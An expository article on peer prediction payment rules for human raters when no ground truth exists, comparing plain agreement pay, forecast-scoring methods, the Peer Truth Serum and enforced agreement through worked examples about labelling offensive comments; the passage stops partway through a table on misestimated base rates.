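# Paying human raters for agreement when only the base rate of labels is known

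## Paying for labels that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for getting people to report honestly when nobody can check their reports. Typically, a company, website or research team pays people to label items such as comments, photographs or answers written by a language model. Because the payer has no list of correct answers, it gives the same item to two people and bases each one's pay on how her label compares with the other's. The rules differ in how they turn that comparison into money and in how much the payer must know about the raters beforehand. Simply paying raters when their labels match requires no such knowledge, but it often rewards lying. The first formal method, from 2004, rewards honesty but requires the payer to know in detail what raters believe about one another. The Peer Truth Serum, a later rule, requires the payer to know only how common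 each label is.

Much of the present demand for labels comes from AI developers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the human preferences that AI companies collect for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers use millions of such comparisons to train their models, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). The theory predates this use and developed around product reviews, seller ratings and academic refereeing.

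### Flat fees and gold labels

The obvious contract pays a fixed sum per item, so a label typed at random earns as much as a considered one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) concludes that careful work is irrational if it takes any extra effort and pays no more. *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) adds that workers paid per item can get through more items in an hour by skipping the reading. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of the news site Slashdot, where users earned "karma" points for moderating comments. Staff noticed ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments.

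A flat fee gives raters no financial reason to be honest, though many are honest anyway, and *How Humans Help LLMs* assumes that annotators mean no harm. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, describe constant pay as giving only a non-strict incentive, meaning that honest and careless raters earn the same amount.

The payer could check some of the raters' reports against gold labels, which are trusted answers from, for instance, an expert. Lehmann argues that where gold labels are available, the payer should use them instead of comparing raters with one another, because a rater who is checked against the truth does best by being honest, whatever the other raters do. In principle, a small chance of a check is enough if the payer raises the reward to match.

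Gold labels take expert time, and a sample of them gives weaker control than one might expect. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a company that inspects n of an annotator's items and pays a bonus if they pass a statistical test. Because the annotator knows this and chooses her effort accordingly, the test sharpens with sample size at a rate of about 1/√(n log n), rather than the exponential rate that standard statistics would suggest. The analysis also requires test questions to have highly certain answers and to look like ordinary questions. Questions chosen this way revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks did. But requiring certainty steers the checking towards items on which hardly anyone disagrees, while a payer often wants human judgement most on the more contested items.

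Some labels have no gold answer to check them against. Faltings (2023), in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, distinguishes objective data, such as a temperature, from subjective data, such as a hotel review, where each reviewer applies her own criteria and the payer wants to learn how opinions are distributed. Miller and colleagues describe cases where a truth exists but can't be used to set pay: only a product's owner may know how often it breaks down, the true outcome may arrive years too late, or the outcome may depend on the report itself, as when a member of an admissions committee can veto a candidate and so make her own low rating come true. Whether a comment is offensive is subjective, like a hotel review. If the payer wants to know how readers react to the comment, an expert's verdict is just one more reaction and can't serve as the gold answer.

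### Signals, reports and peers

Suppose a website pays people to read user comments and label each one "offensive" or "not offensive". A rater's signal is her private conclusion about a comment, and her report is the label she submits. An honest rater reports her signal, but the website sees only the report. The website sends each comment to two raters who do not communicate, and each is the other's peer.

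The base rate, or prior, is the probability, before anyone reads a comment, that a rater will find it offensive. In the example it is 10 per cent. Two raters of the same comment often disagree. The table gives the (invented) probability of each combination of signals for a randomly chosen comment and pair of raters.

| | Peer sees offence | Peer sees none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater sees offence | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
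| Rater sees none | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

If the two raters' judgements were unrelated, both would see offence in 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of cases. The actual figure is four times that, so the raters are responding to something in the comment, though they are far from unanimous. Many different sets of assumptions would fit the table equally well. In one, a quarter of all comments are contentious, each rater has a 40 per cent chance of taking offence at a contentious comment, independently of the other, and nobody takes offence at the rest.

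A rater who has read the comment can say more about her peer than she could before. Her revised belief about the peer's label is her posterior, and it comes from dividing an entry of the table by the total of its row:

- After seeing offence, she expects the peer to see offence with probability 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4.
- After seeing none, she expects the peer to see offence with probability 0.06 / 0.90 ≈ 0.067.

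Without reading the text, a rater would estimate a 0.10 probability that her peer found it offensive. Finding it offensive herself quadruples that estimate, and finding it inoffensive cuts it by a third. Even a rater who found it offensive still thinks there is a 0.6 probability that her peer did not.

When a rater's pay depends on a peer's report, her best report depends on how the peer behaves, so the raters are playing a game. The standard way to analyse it is to look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no rater can raise her expected pay by changing only her own. In a truthful equilibrium, every rater reports her signal, and each earns most by doing so if the others do too. That condition makes the guarantee weaker than the one a gold label gives. The same game usually has other equilibria, including some in which every rater gives the same label without reading the item.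 The analysis also assumes that raters care about average earnings and do not collude.

### Plain agreement pay

The simplest rule of this kind, called output agreement, pays a fixed reward, say 1, when the two reports match and nothing when they differ. Its best-known use is the ESP Game of 2004, in which two strangers see the same image, type words that describe it and score when they type the same word. Waggoner and Chen cite a count of more than a hundred million images labeled through the game, and Faltings credits it with the training data for the first practical computer vision systems. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) notes that the rule remains popular because it is so simple.

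Whether it rewards honesty takes only a few lines to work out. Assume the peer is honest, and consider a rater who has seen x and is thinking of reporting y. She gets 1 exactly when the peer's signal is y, so her expected pay is Pr(y | x), the probability she now gives to the peer having seen y. She earns most by reporting whichever label has the highest such probability. Honesty is therefore her best reply, for every signal she might receive, exactly when

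Pr(x | x) > Pr(y | x) for every label y other than x.

The label a rater sees must also be the one she most expects her peer to see. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) calls such beliefs self-dominating. With two labels, this means that whichever label she sees, she must be more than 50 per cent sure that her peer saw the same one. The payer does not need to know any of these probabilities, as long as the condition holds.

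This holds in many cases. Faltings and colleagues give the examples of two people counting the customers in one restaurant at the same moment, or measuring the temperature at the same place and time. Most players of the ESP Game who see a horse will expect a stranger to see one too.

A rater who finds a comment offensive, however, earns 0.4 on average if she says so and 0.6 if she reports "not offensive". A rater who doesn't find it offensive earns 0.933 by honesty and 0.067 by lying. Reporting "offensive" therefore always lowers a rater's expected payment, and a rater who understands the rule stops doing it. She can also stop reading the comments, because labelling them all "not offensive" matches an honest peer on 0.90 of them, while honest rating matches on only 0.04 + 0.84 = 0.88. Once her peer works this out too, they match every time, and the website pays full price for labels that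 miss the 16 per cent of comments that at least one of them would have found offensive.

Plain agreement pay can fail even when the raters' signals are informative. Seeing offence raised the rater's estimate from 0.10 to 0.40, but the rule requires it to pass 0.50. The rarer a label is, the stronger the evidence needed to pass that threshold, so plain agreement pay tends to fail on rare labels, which are the ones content moderation exists to find. Faltings describes a passenger whose flight with a well-regarded airline lands eight hours late and without his baggage, and who still does better to file a good review. Lehmann describes a rater who recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx", doubting that anyone else will recognise it. Waggoner and Chen show more generally that rules that pay for closeness between reports can elicit the right answer according to the raters' common knowledge,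 meaning what they all know, know that the others know, and so on. That may be all the payer wants when raters are naming the animal in a photograph, but it doesn't help the payer find out what one reader in ten objects to.

### Scoring a forecast

Miller and colleagues repaired the rule with a method for paying forecasters. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that it will rain tomorrow with probability p, and announces a probability y. The next day, the payer gives her a sum that depends on y and on whether it rained. The formula for that sum is called a scoring rule. It is proper if the forecaster maximises her expected score by announcing her true belief, y = p, and strictly proper if every other announcement gives her a strictly lower expected score.

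It is not obvious that such formulas exist, and the natural first guess, paying the forecaster the probability she gave to what actually happened, is not one. (Under that rule anyone who thinks rain more likely than not should announce 100 per cent.) The quadratic rule does work. For a yes-or-no event it pays

- 2y − y² if the event happens,
- 1 − y² if it does not.

A forecaster who believes p and announces y expects p(2y − y²) + (1 − p)(1 − y²), which simplifies to 1 − p + 2py − y². If she announces p, she expects 1 − p + p². Her expected loss from announcing y instead is the difference, p² − 2py + y², or (p − y)². This is positive unless y = p, so the rule is strictly proper.

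The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. It pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is simpler, but its penalties grow without limit as that probability approaches zero, which makes it awkward where some outcomes are rare. A strictly proper rule stays strictly proper if you multiply it by a positive number or add a constant to it.

### Turning a label into a forecast

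A scoring rule requires an outcome that becomes public, and for offensive comments there is none. The idea of Miller and colleagues was to let the peer's report play the part of the weather, and to spare the raters the forecasting. Their method goes like this:

1. The rater submits a label and nothing else.
2. The payer looks up the posterior that goes with that label, meaning the probabilities that someone with this signal would give to each possible signal of a peer.
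3. The payer treats that posterior as the rater's forecast of what her peer will report.
4. When the peer's report arrives, the payer scores the forecast against it with a strictly proper scoring rule, and pays the score.

If the peer reports honestly, the rater does best by reporting honestly too. Her signal gives her a posterior belief about what the peer will report. The payer has a ready-made forecast of the peer's report for each label, and the rater's choice of label determines which forecast is submitted under her name. Only the forecast attached to her real signal matches her posterior, so under a strictly proper scoring rule it earns her the most on average. The proof requires only that different signals lead to different posteriors, a condition that Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance and that fails only by coincidence.

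In the offensive-comment example, the label "offensive" becomes the forecast that the peer will say "offensive" with probability 0.4, and "not offensive" becomes the same forecast with probability 0.067. With the quadratic rule the payments are:

| Rater's report | Peer reports "offensive" | Peer reports "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| "offensive" | 0.640 | 0.840 |
| "not offensive" | 0.129 | 0.996 |

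A rater who saw offence expects to score 0.4 × 0.640 + 0.6 × 0.840 = 0.76 for an honest report and 0.4 × 0.129 + 0.6 × 0.996 ≈ 0.65 for lying. A rater who saw none expects about 0.94 for an honest report and 0.83 for lying. In both cases the gap is 1/9, the square of the distance between the two forecasts. Miller and colleagues use the logarithmic rule in a milder case, where a buyer has had a bad experience with a product but thinks the next buyer has a 0.46 chance of having one too. If she were paid only for agreement, she would do better to report a good experience. Under their method, she scores −0.69 on average for telling the truth and −0.75 for lying.

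In the first row of the table, a rater who says "offensive" earns more when her peer disagrees than when her peer agrees. This is correct, because the method treats her label as a forecast that her peer is more likely to disagree than agree, but it would be hard to explain to raters. To make the payments easier to explain, the payer can subtract an amount that depends only on the peer's report. This doesn't change anyone's incentives, because a rater cannot influence what her peer reports. Subtracting 0.129 from the first column and 0.840 from the second leaves a payment of 0.511 when both say "offensive", 0.156 when both say "not offensive", and nothing when they disagree. The result is agreement pay, with a reward more than three times as large for the rare label.

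Scaling the payments up can also motivate raters to read the comments. Reading changes a rater's answer only on the one comment in ten that she would find offensive. On that comment it raises her expected pay by 1/9 of a unit, so the average gain is just 1/90 of a unit per comment. If she needs one cent to make reading worth the trouble, the unit must exceed 90 cents. In the friendlier form of the scheme, that means prizes of a little over 46 cents for matching on "offensive" and 14 cents for matching on "not offensive". An honest reader then averages 13.6 cents a comment, against 12.6 cents for someone who always clicks "not offensive". Reading does pay more, but only slightly, and most of the money goes on matches that a rater could have got without reading.

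### What the payer has to know

The rater performs no calculation and needs only to trust that the payer has attached the right forecast to each label. The payer, however, must know the whole posterior after every possible signal. In the example, that means knowing both 0.4 and 0.067, which the base rate of 10 per cent does not determine. With the same base rate, both figures would have been 0.10 if the two raters' signals had been unrelated, or 1 and 0 if the raters had always agreed.

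If the payer gets the posteriors wrong, raters can again have a reason to lie. The expected loss under the quadratic rule is the squared distance between belief and forecast, so a rater picks the label whose forecast is nearest to her belief. With forecasts of 0.4 for "offensive" and 0.067 for "not offensive", she reports "offensive" only if she puts the chance that her peer saw offence above about 0.23. Suppose a rater knows that she takes offence more easily than most, and so puts that chance at only 0.2 even when she sees offence herself. She will report "not offensive". The payer's figures therefore have to be close to each rater's beliefs, and one set of figures will work only if all raters update in much the same way. Miller and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested letting raters report their other private information as well. Witkowski and Parkes object that asking for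 all of it is impractical, because even with two kinds of product and two signals, each rater would have to state three probabilities in addition to her label.

Miller and colleagues propose that the payer estimate the posteriors from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes object that this is circular, because the estimate is only sound if people gave those ratings honestly without any special payment, in which case the payer had no problem to solve. The objection seems a little too quick, since a payer could buy a small batch of carefully supervised labels and estimate from those, but it does apply to any figure estimated from unsupervised past ratings, including base rates. Faltings writes that nobody has ever put the method into practice, because it requires the payer to know the posteriors and all raters to have the same ones.

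Any payment rule must rely on some knowledge or assumption about the raters. Waggoner and Chen prove that if the payments ignore what raters know and believe, and nothing restricts what that might be, no rule can make honesty strictly the best reply in every case. How little knowledge is enough remains open, but a base rate is much less to know than a set of posteriors. On a five-point scale, the base rate has four free numbers, while the five posteriors have twenty in all (some of them tied together if the raters are interchangeable). The payer can estimate a base rate from single labels on different items, but estimating posteriors takes pairs of honest labels on the same item. Using a base rate also requires less agreement among the raters, who must start from the same expectations but may draw different conclusions from what they see. Faltings and colleagues wrote that they knew of no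 setting in which identical posteriors were a reasonable assumption, whereas a shared prior had proved workable in several. Their Peer Truth Serum divides the reward for a match by the base rate of the label, so the payer needs to supply only those four numbers, although the rule also assumes a condition on how seeing a label shifts a rater's beliefs.

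## Dividing the reward by the base rate

The Peer Truth Serum pays a rater C/R(r) when she and her peer both report label r, and nothing when their reports differ. R(r) is the base rate of the label, and C is a sum of money that sets the scale. If C is 1 and the base rate of "offensive" is 10 per cent, two raters who both say "offensive" earn 10 each, while two who both say "not offensive" earn 1/0.9 each, or about 1.11.

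Faltings and colleagues also let the payer add an amount that depends on the peer's report but not on the rater's own. As in Miller and colleagues' method, this amount doesn't change which label earns the rater the most.

### Why honesty is the best reply

Assume that the peer is honest, and that R is the prior all raters share before they read the comment. A rater who has seen x and reports y matches her peer with probability Pr(y | x). Leaving the added amount aside, she expects to earn

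C × Pr(y | x) / R(y).

The fraction Pr(y | x) / R(y) is the factor by which reading the comment has changed her estimate that the peer will say y. If the estimate has doubled, reporting y earns her 2C on average, and if it has halved, C/2. She earns most by reporting the label whose probability has grown by the largest factor. Honesty is therefore strictly her best reply, for every signal she might receive, exactly when

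Pr(x | x) / Pr(x) > Pr(y | x) / Pr(y) for every label y other than x.

Faltings and colleagues call such beliefs self-predicting. Plain agreement pay encourages honest reports only if the label a rater saw is the one she considers most probable for her peer, but the Peer Truth Serum requires only that seeing the label raised its probability by a larger proportion than any other label's.

With two labels this condition is mild, because any positive correlation between the two raters' signals satisfies it. Suppose that finding a comment offensive raises a rater's estimate that her peer did too, but only from 0.10 to 0.11. The two probabilities must add up to one, so her estimate for "not offensive" falls from 0.90 to 0.89. Dividing each new estimate by its base rate gives 1.1 for "offensive" and about 0.99 for "not offensive", so "offensive" pays better.

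A rater does best to say "offensive" whenever she thinks the chance that her peer saw offence is above the base rate of 0.10. Plain agreement pay sets that cut-off at 0.50, and the method of Miller and colleagues set it at about 0.23 in the earlier example. The rater who takes offence easily, and so puts the chance at only 0.2, had a reason to lie under both of those rules. Under the Peer Truth Serum, she expects 0.2 × 10 = 2 for saying "offensive" and 0.8 × 1.11 = 0.89 for denying it. She also doesn't need to know how her peer's beliefs shift, because an honest peer reports what they saw regardless of what they conclude from it.

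With three or more labels, positive correlation is no longer enough to ensure that honest reporting earns the most. Suppose the website uses the labels "threat", "insult" and "neither", with base rates of 5, 15 and 80 per cent. A rater who reads a comment as an insult thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that her peer saw an insult and a 20 per cent chance that her peer saw a threat. Her estimate for "insult" has tripled, but her estimate for "threat" has quadrupled, so she expects to earn more by reporting a threat.

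Zhang and colleagues use an equivalent form of the condition, which follows from Bayes' rule. A rater's peer must be more likely to say x when the rater sees x than when she sees anything else. In the three-label example, the peer has a 45 per cent chance of seeing an insult when the rater sees an insult, but a 60 per cent chance when the rater sees a threat, so the condition fails.

One natural way of updating always satisfies the condition. A rater can treat the base rate as a summary of the views of, say, twenty earlier readers of the comment, and then add her own view as the twenty-first. The share of her own label rises, and the shares of all the others shrink by the same factor. Real raters may not think like this. Faltings warns that the condition often fails for particular items even when it holds on average across many.

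### What an honest reader earns

In the offensive-comment example, a rater whose peer is honest can expect the following for each report, with C at 1.

| | Reports "offensive" | Reports "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing offence | 0.4 × 10 = 4.00 | 0.6 × 1.11 = 0.67 |
| After seeing none | 0.067 × 10 = 0.67 | 0.933 × 1.11 = 1.04 |

Honest reporting earns more in both rows. An honest reader sees offence in one comment out of ten, so she earns an average of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1.04 = 1.33 per comment.

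A rater who never reads the comments earns exactly 1, whatever she does. If she always says "offensive", she matches her peer one time in ten and collects 10. If she always says "not offensive", she matches nine times in ten and collects 1.11. Mixing the two answers at random also averages 1. (This holds only while the peer is honest: two raters who both always said "offensive" would each collect 10 every time.)

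The payer can use the added amount to subtract C from every payment, so that raters who don't look earn nothing on average. Faltings and colleagues value this because people with nothing to contribute then have no reason to sign up, and the payer needn't screen them out. The deduction makes some payments negative. With C at 1, a match on "offensive" pays 9, a match on "not offensive" pays 0.11, and a mismatch costs the rater 1. Few websites could fine people for disagreeing, so a payer would probably have to take the deduction from a fixed fee or drop it.

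Reading raises the rater's average pay by 1.33 − 1 = 0.33 units, or C/3. If she values the effort at one cent, C must be more than three cents to make reading worthwhile. At three cents, a match on "offensive" pays 30 cents and a match on "not offensive" pays 3.3 cents. Without the deduction, an honest reader averages four cents a comment and someone who never reads averages three.

The method of Miller and colleagues gave the same one-cent advantage at an average cost of 13.6 cents, because it paid generously for always clicking "not offensive". The Peer Truth Serum pays equally little for both lazy answers. In this example, no cheaper pair of prizes for matching gives the same incentive to read.

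In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, a rater examines each item with probability e and otherwise guesses according to the base rate. Her average score under the Peer Truth Serum then rises linearly with e. In this example it is 1 + e/3, so reading half the comments earns half of the gain from reading them all.

The figure of one third is the correlation between the two raters' signals, (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9). With two labels, reading is always worth C times this correlation. The payer can therefore make honesty pay by knowing only the base rate, but choosing a C that makes reading pay also requires a rough idea of what the effort costs raters and how strongly their judgements are correlated. If the correlation were 0.1 instead of 0.33, C would have to be more than ten cents.

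### Why the divisor has to be the base rate

Other rewards would also make honesty the best reply in the example. Let a be the reward for matching on "offensive" and b the reward for matching on "not offensive". A rater who saw offence does better by being honest if 0.4a > 0.6b, and one who saw none does so if 0.933b > 0.067a. Both conditions hold when a is between 1.5 and 14 times b. Plain agreement pay has a ratio of 1, which is outside that range. The method of Miller and colleagues, with a ratio of about 3.3, and the Peer Truth Serum, with a ratio of 9, are both inside it. Square root agreement, a rule Faltings describes, is also inside the range. It divides by the square root of the probability that both raters give the label, so the rewards here are 5 for "offensive" and 1.09 for "not offensive", but the payer has to know how often pairs of raters agree.

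A payer who knows only the base rate cannot work out the range, because its endpoints, 1.5 and 14, come from the raters' posteriors. But the range includes 9, the ratio of the two base rates, whenever the signals are positively correlated, and it narrows around 9 as raters learn less from reading. If seeing offence raises a rater's estimate only from 0.10 to 0.11, the ratio of the rewards has to be between about 8.1 and 9.1. Only a ratio of 9 works for every rater with self-predicting beliefs, however little those beliefs shift.

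Faltings and colleagues prove the general version, that the Peer Truth Serum is the only rule of its kind apart from the choice of C and the added amount. The proof relies mainly on the requirement that the rule work for raters who update their beliefs in different ways, which the payer doesn't know. When R is the common prior, the rule must make honesty strictly best for every self-predicting update.

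The first is that a person who knows only R must expect the same payment for every label. The proof considers raters who treat the base rate as a summary of more and more earlier readers. As that number grows, a rater's own signal moves their beliefs less, so a rater who saw x and a rater who saw y end up with almost the same posterior, close to R. Each must still prefer to report the label they saw. Since expected payments change smoothly with beliefs, this is possible only if x and y have the same expected payment at R. Faltings and colleagues call such a rule arbitrage-free, meaning that nobody can profit from public information alone.

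The second is that the rater's own label can affect her pay only when it matches the peer's. With two labels this is no restriction, since the payer can rewrite any table of payments in that form by subtracting a constant from each column. With three labels it rules out partial payment for near misses. Suppose that when the peer says z, reporting x pays a little more than reporting y. Reporting x and reporting y must pay equally well at R, so y must pay more than x on average when the peer says x or y. A rater who saw y, and whose estimates for x and y have risen by almost the same factor while her estimate for z has fallen, now thinks those cases are likelier, so she reports y truthfully. But a rater who saw x, and whose estimate for y has risen almost as much as her estimate for x, also expects y to pay more, so she lies. Both raters will be honest only if x and y pay the same when the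 peer says z.

The formula follows from the two properties. If only matches count, someone who knows only R expects reporting x to earn R(x) times the prize for matching on x. That product must equal the same constant C for every label, so the prize is C/R(x).

The proof assumes that payments have an upper limit and that the payer asks raters only for the label. It doesn't apply when the payer knows the raters' posteriors, so the method of Miller and colleagues is not a counterexample. The payer cannot drop the self-predicting condition either. Faltings and colleagues also prove that if raters may update their beliefs in any way, no rule of this type moves the collected reports towards the true distribution of opinions.

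In *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*, Frongillo and Witkowski prove that every rule that collects only a label divides the space of possible beliefs into regions, one for each label that could be a rater's best report. The regions form a power diagram, a weighted version of the map made by assigning each point to the nearest of several fixed points. With two labels, the space is a line from 0 to 1 and the border is a single point, at 0.50 for plain agreement and 0.10 for the Peer Truth Serum. With more labels, the borders of the Peer Truth Serum all meet at R. They use the same geometry to show that many other rules in the literature are unique up to scaling and shifting, and that each is the method of Miller and colleagues with a particular scoring rule.

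### The same formula from a scoring rule

Faltings and colleagues reach the Peer Truth Serum a second time without mentioning honesty. They ask how much each report improves the payer's forecast.

Suppose the payer keeps a running tally of reports and uses the shares, R, as a forecast of the next rater's report. A new report of x with weight ε in the tally raises R(x) to R(x) + ε(1 − R(x)) and multiplies the share of every other label by 1 − ε. The payer then scores the old and new forecasts against the peer's report, using the logarithmic rule.

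- If the peer also says x, the score rises by about ε × (1/R(x) − 1).
- If the peer says anything else, it falls by about ε.

Paying the rater in proportion to this change gives 1/R(x) − 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, which is the Peer Truth Serum with C deducted. In the example, with ε at 0.001, a report of "offensive" moves the forecast from 0.1 to 0.1009. The logarithmic score rises by 0.009 if the peer agrees and falls by 0.001 if the peer disagrees. A match on a rare label earns more because the report raises the forecast of that label by a larger proportion.

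Faltings concludes from this that the total cost can be bounded. If each rater is paid for how much her report improves the forecast, the payments add up to the total improvement, which has a limit. He writes that no other known mechanism can guarantee a bounded budget. The guarantee suits a hotel whose reviews accumulate in one tally, where later reviews matter less and earn less. It is little use to a website with a steady stream of new comments, because each comment starts again from the base rate and the website has to pay for every honest reading.

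The result also depends on using the logarithmic rule. With the quadratic rule, the same derivation gives 2 − 2R(x) for a match and −2R(x) for a mismatch. For two labels, this is the Peer Truth Serum on a different scale, because subtracting a constant from each column leaves prizes in the ratio of 9 to 1. For three or more labels, it is a different rule, because the penalty for a mismatch depends on the rater's own label, and it rewards the label whose probability has risen most in percentage points rather than in proportion.

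Neither version is safer in general. In the example with threats and insults, a rater who sees a threat raises her estimate for "threat" from 5 to 30 per cent and for "insult" from 15 to 60 per cent. The Peer Truth Serum rewards her for answering honestly, because the sixfold rise for "threat" earns more than the fourfold rise for "insult", but the quadratic version pays her more to say "insult". If she sees an insult instead, only the quadratic version rewards her for answering honestly.

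### Rare labels and large prizes

The payment for a match grows as the label gets rarer. Suppose a rater finds only one comment in a hundred offensive, and the correlation between raters is still one third. If C stays at three cents, the average cost stays at four cents a comment, but a match on "offensive" now pays three dollars and happens about once in 300 comments.

An honest rater who labels only one batch of 100 comments earns four dollars on average, compared with three for someone who never reads them. But there is a 71 per cent chance that she wins no three-dollar prize, in which case she earns about two cents less than she would have by always clicking "not offensive" on the same batch. Most people who do a single batch will therefore not see any financial benefit from reading the comments.

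To keep every payment between zero and a chosen maximum, Faltings and colleagues suggest setting C to that maximum multiplied by the smallest base rate. However, this cap also shrinks the incentive to read the comments. With a maximum of 30 cents, C is 3 cents when one comment in ten is offensive and 0.3 cents when one in a hundred is. In the second case, reading a comment is worth only a tenth of a cent, so a payer who needs to cover a cent of effort has to allow larger payments or find another way of selecting comments.

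### Bonuses, thresholds and risk

So far we have assumed that raters care only about their average pay. That seems close enough for a single comment at these stakes. A rater who saw offence has a 0.4 chance of 30 cents if she reports it and a 0.6 chance of 3.3 cents if she lies. Lying would attract her only if she valued 30 cents less than one and a half times as much as 3.3 cents.

Bonuses are more of a problem. Employers often pay a fixed sum to anyone whose score passes a threshold, because it is cheap and simple. Zhang and colleagues add the case of students who grade one another's work and care about their letter grade rather than their numerical score. Suppose the website adds up a rater's scores over 20 comments, with C at 1, and pays a bonus if the total reaches 40. An honest reader, whose average total is about 27, reaches 40 about 6 per cent of the time. Someone who answers "offensive"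 to every comment without reading it needs four matches at 10 each, and gets them about 13 per cent of the time, even though her average total is lower.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, which they call stochastically dominant truthfulness. If a rater's peer is honest, then for every threshold t, honesty must make her at least as likely to score t or more as any other strategy would. Equivalently, honesty is a best reply for every rater who prefers more to less, whether she avoids risk, seeks it or cares only about the bonus.

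The Peer Truth Serum fails this test on a single comment. An honest rater wins the top payment of 10 with probability 0.04, while a rater who always says "offensive" wins it with probability 0.10. The honest rater is also less likely to earn anything at all, with a chance of 88 per cent compared with 90 per cent for a rater who always says "not offensive". Averaging over more comments doesn't fix this. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the scores on separate items are independent, honesty dominates for the average only if it dominates for each item.

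Miller and colleagues had already suggested paying in lottery tickets to deal with cautious raters. The payer converts each score into a chance of winning one fixed prize. In the example, the prize is 30 cents. A match on "offensive" always wins, a match on "not offensive" wins with probability 1/9, and a mismatch never wins. Since a rater either wins the prize or gets nothing, every rater wants to maximise her chance of winning, which is proportional to her average score. An honest reader wins 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for someone who never reads.

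The lottery makes the scores noisier, so it is harder to tell from them who is working. Zhang and colleagues measure this by sensitivity, the rate at which the average score rises with effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. A single lottery for a whole batch removes most of the sensitivity. Drawing a separate lottery for each comment and averaging the results preserves a good part of it, but in the example the payer would still need about three and a half times as many comments to tell a diligent rater from a lazy one as reliably as without the lottery.

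### Enforced agreement

Their own proposal, enforced agreement, avoids the lottery and returns to plain agreement pay with one change. It requires each rater to label a batch of items, and with two labels it works like this:

1. The payer decides in advance how many items in the batch should carry each label, for example 10 "offensive" and 90 "not offensive".
2. If the rater's labels don't fit those numbers, the payer picks items at random from the label she used too often and switches them, for the purpose of scoring.
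3. The rater's score is the share of items on which her adjusted labels match her peer's.

Under plain agreement pay, a lazy rater who always says "not offensive" matches on 90 of a hundred comments, while an honest rater matches on 88. Under enforced agreement, the payer switches 10 of the lazy rater's labels, chosen at random, to "offensive", so she matches on 90 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 82 comments on average. The payer doesn't change the labels of an honest rater who finds exactly 10 comments offensive, so that rater still matches on 88.

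The totals are fixed, so a rater can change her score only by swapping labels. For every comment she found offensive but labels "not offensive", she must label "offensive" a comment she didn't find offensive. In the example, this swap lowers the "offensive" label's chance of a match from 0.4 to 0.067, and the "not offensive" label's chance from 0.933 to 0.6. Both chances fall whenever signals are self-predicting. Every swap therefore shifts the whole distribution of her score downwards, so honesty dominates whatever the threshold.

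The argument works for any target numbers, so with two labels the payer doesn't need the base rate. But the guarantee is weaker in one respect, because some lies don't lower the rater's expected score. If the target is 50 "offensive" labels and the rater found only 10 comments offensive, the payer will switch 40 others at random. She could switch those 40 herself and expect the same score, and the payer would receive a badly inflated set of labels. With a target close to the base rate, she could switch far fewer labels without lowering her expected score.

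Zhang and colleagues compared the mechanisms in simulations, with error rates estimated from real labelling projects. With two labels, enforced agreement had the highest sensitivity of all the rules that meet the stronger standard, except when the base rate was within about three percentage points of one half. In that range, the Peer Truth Serum with lotteries did better. In most other cases, enforced agreement beat the Peer Truth Serum with lotteries even with an uninformed target of half and half.

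They also estimated the cost of getting a given level of effort from 50 simulated raters, each labelling 50 of 500 items. The error rates came from 18 people who had judged whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. Enforced agreement paired with a bonus for passing a threshold cost less than any of the ordinary mechanisms paired with pay proportional to score, and the saving grew with the effort required. The simulated raters calculated their optimal effort exactly, which paid people may not do. The more common label made up only about two thirds of the total, so the result is weak evidence about labels as rare as those in content moderation.

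With three or more labels, most of the advantage disappears. For three, Zhang and colleagues prove that enforced agreement meets the stronger standard only if, for each label, all the other signals predict it equally badly. The case of threats and insults fails this condition. When the condition fails, the payer can still make honesty best on average, but only by knowing the raters' full posteriors, which the Peer Truth Serum was meant to make unnecessary. Of the rules they tested for more than two labels that kept the stronger guarantee, the Peer Truth Serum with a lottery for each item was the most sensitive. Neither rule guarantees honesty when raters compete for rank, because a rater might improve her chance of beating the others by changing how her score varies with theirs.

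Plain agreement pay may be enough for comparisons. When a rater says which of two items is better and the payer has shuffled them, each answer has a base rate of one half. The Peer Truth Serum then pays the same for either match, which makes it plain agreement pay. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole rankings, such as a reviewer's ordering of conference papers, by paying for the number of pairs that two raters put in the same order. It proves that honesty then dominates in the stronger sense, even if some raters are more accurate than others. The proof requires the items to be interchangeable before anyone examines them, a condition that a famous author's name on one of the papers would break.

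## When the base rate is wrong or unknown

The argument for honesty under the Peer Truth Serum assumed that R was the raters' actual prior. A payer usually has only an estimate of that prior, and a new website may have none.

### How far off R can be

Let r be the payer's figure for "offensive", so that 1 − r is the figure for "not offensive", and keep C at 1. Honesty pays better for a rater who saw offence when 0.4/r > 0.6/(1 − r), or r < 0.4, and for one who saw none when 0.933/(1 − r) > 0.067/r, or r > 0.067. Both are therefore honest exactly when

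0.067 < r < 0.4.

The limits are the posteriors of the two kinds of rater, and the true base rate lies between them because it is their weighted average.

The table gives expected payments for four values of R when the peer is honest.

| R for "offensive" | Saw offence, says "offensive" | Saw offence, says "not offensive" | Saw none, says "offensive" | Saw none, says "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
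| 0.05 | 8.00 | 0.63 | 1.33 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 4.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.04 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.13 | 1.87 |

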